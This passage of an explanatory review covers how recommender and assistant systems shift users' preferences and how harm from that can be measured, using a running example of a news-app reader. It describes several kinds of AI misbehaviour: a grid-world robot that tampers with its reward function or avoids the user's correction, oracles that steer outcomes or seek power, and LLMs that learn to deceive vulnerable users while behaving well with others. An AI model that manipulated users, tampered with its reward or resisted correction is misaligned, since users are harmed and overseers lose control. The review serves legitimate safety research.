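|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

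Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its harm, $h$, is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A system that maximises survival would be indifferent between the treatments. One that maximises $U - \lambda h$, with λ above zero, would choose Treatment 1, as Richens and colleagues say doctors do.

They also prove that no objective that scores only actual outcomes can reliably replace this one. Under fairly weak conditions, the way outcomes depend on actions could change so that the objective rewards needless harm, even after retraining. In a model of aripiprazole dosing, they find that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's treatment effect.

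The figure of 0.1 depends on a joint distribution that a trial would not reveal. It assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, the harm would be zero, and if only patients who would have recovered were allergic, it would be 0.2. Survival would be 80% in every case. A trial that recorded only survival could not distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2, and the harm of either could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. This loss depends on two potential outcomes at once, which Koch and Imai's condition rules out.

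Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments a harm of 0.2, losing the distinction that motivated the measure. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that, in its setting, an extra assumption called counterfactual monotonicity makes harm identifiable, giving a single value rather than a range. It advises caution in high-stakes uses because no experiment can verify the assumption.

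In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to counting the people an action harms, even when the count is available. They describe two hypothetical trials for latent tuberculosis. One compares strong antibiotics with no treatment, and the other compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. They rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
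|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But the two trials together imply that at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing such averages because they cannot form a cycle and can be estimated from a trial.

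The objection applies less directly to Richens and colleagues' formula, which includes the size of each loss and uses the same default throughout. But companies rarely keep one default. If the company behind Mira's app compares each new recommender with the previous one and adopts it whenever more users gain than lose, a series of apparent improvements could leave most users worse off than they were with the first version.

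Mira's case poses another difficulty even if the company knows both of her histories. The formula uses the same *U* for the actual and counterfactual outcomes. That is reasonable for patients who want to survive under either treatment, but the recommender changes the utility function.

| Tastes used | Recommender's feed | Chronological list | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual tastes for both | 7.6 | 4.1 | 0 |
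| Her counterfactual tastes for both | 4.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Each feed by the tastes that go with it | 7.6 | 6.5 | 0 |

The formula can accommodate the last row if the company treats Mira's tastes as part of the outcome *y*, so that a single *U* covers every combination of feed and tastes. To define this *U*, the company has to decide whether 7.6 for a woman who loves commentary is really more than 6.5 for the same woman had she kept her interest in the council. Her choices in either life would not settle this, because in each life she has only one set of tastes.

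Richens and colleagues consider systems that influence preferences in a comparison with path-specific objectives. They suggest splitting harm by causal path and giving each path its own λ. A company could then be especially averse to harm that reaches Mira through her changed tastes, but it would still have to choose a row of the table to calculate that harm.

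## Simulating the missing preferences from users' past behaviour

Two of the three rows in that table use the tastes Mira would have had with the chronological list, so the company has to estimate those tastes. It has plenty of records of what users saw and clicked. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on such records to learn how preferences change, and then simulate how the same users' preferences would have changed with a different recommender. In earlier simulations, including the one that Farquhar and colleagues used, researchers wrote the equations for changing tastes by hand.

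### From clicks to a simulated user

At each step *t*, the recommender shows a slate $s_t$, a list of items, and the user picks one of them, $x_t$. Items and preferences are both vectors, and the value of an item to the user is the product $u_t^\top x_t$, where $u_t$ is the user's preferences at that moment. The company records the slates and the choices but never sees $u_t$.

A choice model connects the two. In its basic form, the probability that the user picks item *x* is

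$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) = \dfrac{e^{\beta\, u_t^\top x}}{\sum_{x' \in s_t} e^{\beta\, u_t^\top x'}}$

The number β describes how consistently the user picks their favourite item. When β is zero, the user picks at random, and when it is high, the user nearly always picks the favourite.

The network reads a user's history and produces a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The choice model turns this into a prediction of the next click, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded clicks. To estimate what Mira would have preferred in June with another feed, the company would then proceed as follows:

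1. One network reads her clicks from January to June and estimates what she preferred in January.
2. A second network starts from that estimate, takes a slate from the default policy, and predicts a click.
3. The program adds the slate and the click to her simulated history and repeats the second step until it reaches June.
4. It runs the whole simulation many times, which gives a distribution over her possible tastes in June.

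Like Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline, this simulation keeps only a starting point and samples everything later anew, so it also assumes a version of cross-world independence. Suppose a friend of Mira's won a council seat in March, which would have made Mira more interested in local news whichever feed she used. The simulation leaves out the friend's win and its effect on her. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the first network recovers only a user's initial preferences, not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expects the feed to show her next.

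### Natural preference shifts and the penalty

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's users with people who knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. No such people exist, so the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random. They call the resulting changes in preference "natural preference shifts".

They then define a distance between the preferences that develop under a new policy π and a "safe" set of preferences, such as the natural ones:

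$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \displaystyle\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$

Both terms measure the value of the items the user chose under π. The first uses the preferences that formed under π, and the second uses the safe preferences. If the chronological list is the safe policy, Mira's distance for one day's feed is 7.6 − 4.0 = 3.6.

*D* measures how much of a feed's apparent value depends on the change in the user's tastes. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can be negative, and it can be zero even when tastes have changed a great deal. If the recommender had given Mira a passion for gardening but still showed her only stories that she would have valued equally without that passion, *D* would be zero.

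The training objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, one from the natural preferences $u^{\text{rnd}}$ and one from the user's initial preferences $u_0$. After collecting terms and rescaling, the recommender maximises

$\displaystyle\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1'\,(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_0 + \nu_2'\,(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$

The weights $\nu_1'$ and $\nu_2'$ are both 1 in the experiments, so a feed scores well if its items suit the user's present, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets, because they do not claim that any one of the three is the right standard.

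### An experiment with simulated users

Nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check the estimates, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them and −1 if it points the opposite way.

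All users start with preferences near 130°. They drift towards tastes they expect their feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from a theory in economics. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so a recommender can please them most reliably near 270°. With a random feed, they tend to drift towards 80°. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to plan for long-term engagement pushes them to 270° instead.

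The networks learned from logs of 10,000 simulated runs of 10 steps each, with a quarter of the runs held back for validation. The researchers then compared recommenders with and without the penalty. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs. The "true" columns use the equations that govern the simulated users, and the "estimated" columns use the networks. (The sums are affected slightly by rounding.)

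| Preferences used to value the items | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those formed with the recommender | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raises the feed's value, measured by users' natural preferences, from −1.09 to 4.57. Without the penalty, the recommender had changed its users' tastes so much that, on balance, they would have disliked their feeds if their tastes had developed naturally.

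The estimates rank the two systems correctly, but they get a sign wrong. The networks' estimate of the value that users' natural preferences would have given their feeds under the unpenalised system is +2.05, when the true value is negative. The true distance from natural preferences, *D*, is 8.58 for the unpenalised system and 0.71 for the penalised one, a ratio of about twelve to one. The estimated distances are 3.53 and 1.54, a ratio of little more than two to one.

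A company that only had to choose between these two systems would therefore choose correctly. But if its rule was to reject any recommender whose feed users would naturally have disliked, it would approve the manipulative one.

The researchers also trained both systems entirely on simulated clicks from the networks, as a company would have to if it did not want to experiment on its users. The estimate for the unpenalised system again had the wrong sign (+1.48, against a true value of −1.83). But the penalised system still scored 4.43 by true natural preferences, nearly as high as with the true equations. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to use the method, because a fairly inaccurate model of users was good enough to train a much less manipulative recommender.

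### Logs that already contained the default

The data for the networks was unusually helpful. In half of the logged runs, the recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time, so about 40% of all logged steps were samples of the default policy. The researchers did this to represent a company that had already deployed something close to the default. Even so, the counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse than the method's other estimates. Carroll and colleagues think this is partly because they concern a different policy from the ones in the logs.

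Mira's company may never have shown anyone the chronological list for six months. Its logs are still more useful than a correlation between commentary in the feed and a liking for commentary, because the company knows what information the recommender used. If two readers have identical recorded histories and the recommender shows them different stories partly by chance, comparing the two readers amounts to a small experiment.

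That works only where the recommender chooses some of what it shows at random. After Mira has clicked on commentary for a month, the recommender may never again show a page of council reports to anyone with a history like hers. The logs then contain no example of how such a reader would respond, so the network has to extrapolate. The company could fill the gap by giving a random group of new users the list from the start. It could also check the simulator by comparing its predicted clicks with that group's real ones.

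### A random feed as a stand-in for no recommender

Random picks remove the recommender's control over what users see, but not its influence on what writers produce. Suppose 70% of the articles on Mira's app are commentary because of that influence. A random feed would give her seven pieces of commentary in every ten articles, where the chronological list gave her three. Her "natural" tastes would lean towards commentary, and the recommender would seem to have changed her less than it did. The experiment avoided this problem because its catalogue had equal numbers of every kind of item.

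The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate. A real reader who opened a news app and found ten random articles from the whole catalogue would probably close it and form her tastes from the radio or friends instead. Carroll and colleagues offer natural shifts only as one example of a change they trust, and accept that the penalty will also apply to some harmless changes.

### What clicks cannot show

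The third assumption is that the company knows the choice model. Carroll and colleagues consider this almost unavoidable. Some algorithms learn a choice model and how preferences change at the same time, but the standard one assumes that the change is linear and that the number of hidden variables is known. When Carroll and colleagues tested a choice model with the wrong values of β, the estimates remained nearly as good as the best possible ones, though larger errors made them worse. The wrong model also predicted clicks less accurately, so a designer could tell that something was wrong.

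Some mistakes produce no such warning. Suppose Mira sees one piece of commentary and one local report, and picks the commentary 80% of the time. Her June values of 0.9 for commentary and 0.2 for local reports produce this rate if β is 2, but so do values half as far apart if β is 4. The formula contains only β multiplied by the difference in value, so we can estimate only that product from her clicks. If Mira picks commentary more often in June than in March, she may have come to like it more, or she may have become more consistent in choosing what she already liked (a higher β). Both predict the same clicks, but only the first is a change in preference.

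Clicks also don't reveal the overall level of value. If every story were worth 0.1 more to Mira in June than the company believes, she would still make the same choices, because the differences between stories would be the same. But *D* compares values across two sets of tastes, so with ten stories a day it would rise from 3.6 to 4.6. The experiment rules this out by giving every preference vector the same length, so that no user can come to enjoy everything more. A real app could record when Mira closes it, but this would determine the level only if closing the app were worth the same to her with either set of tastes.

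*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a similar result for a standard model in which people compare short stretches of an AI system's behaviour. In tasks that can end at different times, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best, but it doesn't change any of the comparisons. Perfectly consistent choices can also hide how strong a preference is. If Mira always picked the commentary, the company would know she preferred it but not by how much.

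Ambiguities of this kind persist even with infinite data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions each kind of data leaves indistinguishable, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. Often it doesn't matter. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), many researchers could ignore the ambiguity because every reward function that fitted their data was equally good for their purpose. It became a problem when they used a learned reward function in a new environment. Valuing Mira's feed by the tastes she would have had without the AI system is much more like using a reward function in a new environment than predicting her next click in her usual feed is.

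All of this still assumes that people choose roughly according to their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument from the first section drops that assumption. They prove that even if the company could predict what Mira would do in every possible situation, any set of wants would be compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because one possible planner produces Mira's behaviour whatever the wants are.

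Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, but here that doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any account of Mira's wants and planning has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd accounts add almost nothing to that program:

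- Mira wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and she plans as badly as possible.

A sensible account, with her real wants and particular biases, is probably longer than any of these. Reversing both her wants and her planning gives another account of nearly the same length. (Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument applies only to reasonable languages, not rigged ones.) If an AI system made no further assumptions about Mira, then whatever it did, she might have wants for which its loss was at least half the worst possible.

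Nobody seriously believes that Mira plans as badly as possible, but she might open the news app's commentary from habit rather than enjoyment, as the first section noted. If so, her behaviour has changed but her liking for commentary has not. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that would settle such cases "normative". People seem to share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

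The company could ask Mira whether she enjoys the commentary, but Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) warn in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may not report their preferences honestly. They also note that many platforms have stopped using ratings because past behaviour predicts behaviour better. That is a poor reason to drop ratings if the aim is to find out whether people's behaviour differs from their preferences.

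### Language models that play the user

A language model can replace the learned network. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) places users simulated this way in a loop with a recommender. A language model first writes each user a base profile from that person's real history. A second profile changes during the simulation, so the user can acquire new interests without entirely losing the old ones. This approach is attractive for Mira's company because the model has general knowledge about people, and so might predict how she would respond to a feed that appears nowhere in the logs, provided that the simulated preferences change as hers would.

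Most of the published accuracy figures concern attitudes at a single time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read each person's interview and survey answers and predicted that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey. It was right 72.8% of the time. Participants who took the survey again two weeks later matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time. A simulation that knew only demographic facts was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer, which scores 59.3%. (*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85% often quoted from an earlier version of the study is a percentage of people's agreement with themselves, not of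 all answers.)

A model can get a high score of this kind while capturing little of what distinguishes one person from another. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0% for "digital twins", which are language models that imitate particular people. Yet on most questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was below 0.30. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that some studies report much higher correlations because they compare each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. A twin can do well on that test by reproducing preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as liking holidays more than taxes. Testing whether a twin can distinguish Mira from other readers requires a correlation across people on the same question.

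Testing a model on people's later answers is not enough to show whether it can predict change either. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds personas of 6,276 members of a Dutch panel from their answers before 2023 and compares them with answers from 2023 onwards. A persona that only repeated someone's earlier views would still be right if that person's views hadn't changed. Zhang and Ma tested sensitivity to time more directly, using a panel surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date and information about world events hardly improved their predictions.

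Simulated people can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, with simulated people who answered twice independently. The real people switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With one model, people simulated by existing methods switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, so a company that used those methods would see shifts in preference that no feed had caused. The paper's method lowered the rate to 7.4%, which suggests that this fault can be fixed.

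### Do language models change their minds as people do?

Three studies from 2026 tested simulations of how people change, and the results are much worse than the figures for a single point in time. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections, and mark the replies that change their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight language models then played the person who had posted and judged whether each reply had changed their mind. Their error rates ranged from 41% for GPT-5.5 to 46%, while random guessing would give 50%.

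When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was wrong, it mostly accepted arguments that had not persuaded the real person, while GLM-4.7's errors were mostly rejections of arguments that had. The same recommender could therefore look manipulative or harmless depending on which model simulated its users.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK rate their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three comments. Six language models simulated each person individually. When given the person's true starting view, the models' predictions of the final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Five of the six showed no overall lean in either direction. But the simulated views changed more often than people's real views did and by smaller amounts,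 and the simulated opinions about which comments were convincing had almost no relation to those of the real people.

All six models failed when they had to guess a person's starting view from their demographics and personality. This is a serious problem for a long simulation, because each step starts from the previous step's output. Even if the simulation begins with real opinions, small errors move it away from them, and the model then has to predict from the kind of unrealistic starting point it handles badly. Pohl and colleagues call this danger "simulation drift". Their experiment covered one round of reading, whereas a simulation of Mira from January to June would have about 150 daily rounds.

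*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations of 341 people who saw how others had rated a political statement and could then revise their own rating. Across 12 openly available models, the simulated changes correlated only weakly with the real ones, and 11 of the models moved towards the group more strongly than people did. The simulations used short personal profiles, so richer profiles might improve the results. Stronger models might too, although newer and more capable models did not consistently perform better in Pohl and colleagues' tests.

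To estimate counterfactual preferences, the company would have to prompt the model to simulate the same person with two different feeds. Zhang and Ma warn that changing one detail in a prompt can also change other details the model associates with it. If a prompt gives someone's age as 65, the model may also simulate them as retired and in poorer health. If it says that Mira reads a chronological feed, the model may simulate the sort of person who chooses one, instead of Mira with a different feed.

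*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) comes closest to testing such a pair of predictions. It uses two experiments, on organ donation and green energy, in which about 600 people each saw either an opt-in or an opt-out version of a choice. GPT-5.4 predicted what each person would do under both versions, using a profile of some 127,000 characters per person. The average effects it predicted, −0.28 and −0.20 on a probability scale, were substantially biased. Randomisation let the researchers check these averages, but they could not check both predictions for any one person, because each person saw only one version.

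## Keeping the judging preferences out of the system's reach

Nobody can check what a simulated user would have wanted, so Mira's company might prefer to judge its recommender by recorded preferences. The recommender must not be able to influence the record, or it could raise its score by changing what people want instead of serving them.

The simplest way to get such a record is to make it early. In January the company asks Mira to choose between pairs of stories, trains a model to predict her choices, and freezes the model so that her later behavior can't change it. The company then trains the recommender to score well by the frozen model. A piece of commentary that was worth 0.3 to Mira in January still scores 0.3 in June, even though she now values it at 0.9, so the recommender gets no extra reward for having made her like it.

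This is the fixed-state substitute for a path-specific objective, using a learned model instead of a direct measurement. The company can observe all the data it needs, but it has to assume that preferences from January are still a fair standard in June. It also has to hope that the model represents Mira's preferences accurately, because her later complaints can't correct a frozen model.

### Letting the user correct the record

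*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies systems whose reward function the user can update while they run. The danger is that the system will interfere with the updates. In the paper's example, a robot in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by. The robot can also change the reward function itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising robot uses those squares to make the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

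One remedy is current-reward optimisation. At each step *k*, the robot imagines possible futures and scores all of them by the reward function in force at that moment:

$\displaystyle\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, *m* is the last step, and $\Theta_k$ is the current setting of the reward function. An ordinary robot would use $\Theta_t$, the setting at the time of each reward, which it can influence. A robot that uses $\Theta_k$ gains nothing from making diamonds or rocks count for more later.

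The robot may still resist correction, depending on how it predicts its own behaviour. If it takes into account that a corrected robot would collect diamonds, it avoids the user, because its present reward function favours rocks. If it plans as though it will always pursue its present reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents, as the first robot does, or to let people change it, as the second does.

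Current-reward optimisation needs no information about a world that never happened, because the current reward function is always available. Even for the robot that accepts correction, though, the method assumes that the reward function concerns the state of the world and not its own future settings. It also assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the robot does.

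Privacy is a reasonable assumption about a piece of software, but a person's preferences also guide their behaviour. Suppose the recommender uses Mira's January tastes to score the stories she actually reads. If she came to prefer commentary, she would skip the local reports, and the score would fall. The recommender therefore has an incentive to stop her from developing a taste for commentary, even though it never uses her later tastes for scoring.

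### How early preferences become entrenched

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing preferences, describe this kind of incentive in a cooking game. A person and a robot share a kitchen, where the person can either put onions into pots or deliver finished soups. At first the person cares only about delivering soups, but people in this game come to enjoy whatever they do. Putting one onion in a pot would shift half of the person's preference from soups to onions. A robot that judges everything by the person's initial preferences therefore has a reason to block the person's way to the pot, even when the onion would help them both get a higher score.

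The preferences a system protects can depend on when it measures them. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob never wants to see them until he believes in them, and from then on he always does. A system that measures his preferences before he becomes a believer will leave him alone. If it measures them afterwards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to draw him back in if he loses interest.

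Measuring Bob's preferences again from time to time may not help, because if he is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same. A frozen model could also do harm when the initial preferences came from the person alone. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage these patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

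The same concern applies to whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values change through cultural drift, from one generation to the next, and when circumstances shift abruptly. It criticises alignment methods that treat a particular set of values as a fixed target. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that people will lose trust in an AI system that fails to follow legitimate changes in their moral views. But updating the target is not enough, because the system itself may have caused some of the changes.

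### What the reward function would have become

A designer who wants to allow for change, but not for change caused by the system, can use a counterfactual reward function. The system predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then pursues that:

$\displaystyle\sum_{t} R(S_t;\, \tilde\Theta_t)$

The states $S_t$ come from what the system does, while $\tilde\Theta_t$ comes from the world in which it followed the safe policy. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. A robot that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

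The system can no longer gain by steering the reward function, but it may still gain by learning more about what the reward function would have been. Everitt and colleagues consider this incentive mostly desirable, though they warn that a system might forcefully interrogate its user. In Mira's case, the system might keep giving her questionnaires.

The main assumption is that the causes of the reward function can be learned and work the same way in both worlds. The grid world easily satisfies this, because a visit to the user always has the same effect. With people, the formula has the problem described in the first section, because it evaluates the stories Mira actually gets by the tastes she would have had with the chronological list.

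A counterfactual reward function can also make the system ignore a real request. Suppose the commentary makes Mira so anxious that she asks for less politics. If she would never have asked for this with the chronological list, a system that follows the counterfactual has no reason to comply. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest building the system so that it does not resist changes to how it learns its reward function. If the counterfactual caused trouble, the user could switch the system to the current reward function.

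### Making the default world happen at random

The company could observe preferences under the default policy if it sometimes followed that policy. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a design for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions might choose self-fulfilling answers, or answers that persuade people to give it more power.

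Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the system shuts down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automated process then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of *F*. An example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, its expectation of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer. It can't tell in advance whether an erasure will occur, so it gives this answer every time.

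Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, a prediction of 6 would raise the profit to 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 plus 6.3 is 10.5. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which nobody read the prediction, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its predictions were still wrong when investors read them, because it was predicting what the profit would have been if they hadn't.

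The design was meant for predictions, but Mira's company could adapt it to preferences:

1. Give a random 1% of new users the chronological list from January to June.
2. Measure those users' tastes in June.
3. Train a model to predict these tastes from January records, using only this group.
4. Use the model's predictions to judge the recommender's feed for everyone else.

The company would then have real data about tastes under the default policy, and the recommender could not change the standard by changing the tastes of the people it serves. This assumes that the recommender can't interfere with the measurement, and that its effects on other users don't spill over to the 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke have to rule out a similar spillover. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the second oracle's answer would influence the world the first was predicting.

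The predictions would still describe people like Mira, not Mira herself. As with the randomised experiment discussed earlier, they are enough to score a recommender that chooses stories using only January records, but not one that responds to later clicks.

The method is also slow, because the company would have to wait six months for each group's results. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version of the oracle in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. No real answers are lost, but the planning model has to supply the outcomes. To measure preferences this way, the company would again have to simulate its users.

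### Derek and the life of a poet

Even if the company overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what each person would have wanted, a system could still serve people badly. In the earlier example of the would-be poet, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek, all four methods would lead his assistant to push him into a life he would come to dislike.

| Method | Preferences that decide whether to encourage Derek | What the assistant does |
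|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The ambition he had at the start | Encourages him and keeps doing so |
| Current-reward optimisation | The ambition he has now | Encourages him until he dislikes the life |
| Counterfactual reward function | The ambition he would have kept without encouragement | Encourages him and keeps doing so |
| Counterfactual oracle, adapted to preferences | The ambition that people like him keep without encouragement | Encourages him and keeps doing so |

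In Carroll and colleagues' model, each further step of Derek's life as a poet is worth −10 by his new preferences. After a hundred steps the total is −1,000, but the frozen model still counts every step as a success. They point out that the example could be arbitrarily bad, since the initial preferences put no limit on how unhappy the later Derek may be.

Judging by how Derek's preferences would have evolved naturally does not help, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. The company is not missing any data, but the method excludes Derek's dislike of poetry because it exists only in the world where the assistant has influenced him.

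Someone might reply that the assistant is right to help. People often choose difficult lives for something they care about, and an assistant that held Derek back for his own good would be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict is a moral judgement. But the reply is more convincing before Derek becomes a poet than after he has spent years in a life he no longer wants, when an assistant following the frozen model would still urge him on.

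Current-reward optimisation does better at that stage because it eventually takes Derek's new preferences into account. But if he gave up poetry and his ambition returned, the assistant would start encouraging him again. An assistant that planned ahead and scored each day by the preferences Derek would have that day would leave him alone from the start, because the unhappy days would lower its score. However, it could also raise its score by giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy, which the four methods were meant to prevent.

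### Planning only one step ahead

A system with a short planning horizon might be able to use people's present preferences safely. If it looks only one step ahead, it gets no credit for later benefits from changing them. The company can also observe the preferences it needs, or at least infer them from what people do now.

Bob's case shows how this could work. By his original preferences, each step without conspiracy theories is worth 10 and each step with them is worth −100. Once he believes in them, each step with them is worth 100. If the system counts every step by the preferences Bob has at the time, its total depends on how far ahead it plans:

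| Steps planned | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and one that plans three steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward per step is eventually higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

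A short horizon can also leave out the later harm that influence does. In the earlier clickbait example, a system that plans one day ahead chooses clickbait because it scores 3 points that day, while a good article scores 2. This destroys the reader's trust at once. A system that plans for ten days shows good articles for nine days and clickbait on the last, and scores 21 in total. An assistant with a one-step horizon would also push Derek into poetry, since his ambition makes that the best next step.

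Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might reward a system for getting users addicted, which a one-step system could not plan to do. The right horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible on a particular platform, and there may be no horizon that prevents all the harmful ones.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by how much watching it was expected to lead to over the whole session. That prediction includes the effects of later recommendations, even though the choice looks like a one-step decision. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, this process leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. They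 add that real recommenders are more complicated, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in practice.

### Training language models on human approval

Companies often train language models with a preference model. People compare pairs of responses, the preference model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the language model learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Companies now also use material based on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

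This resembles the frozen preference model from the start of the section, because the language model can't change ratings that people have already given. But the raters judged each response after reading it. If flattery or a confident tone raised their ratings, the preference model learns to reward those qualities, and freezing the model doesn't correct this.

Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this kind of training to judging by a person's final preferences when each word counts as a step. When each reply counts as a step, the training is closer to planning one step ahead. If a company used a model of a user's initial preferences to train a chatbot over long simulated conversations, the result would resemble Derek's assistant.

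The risk is more direct when companies train on users' own reactions. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behave well with the others, which would make the problem hard to notice in average results. These results show that the training method can reward manipulation, though simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones.

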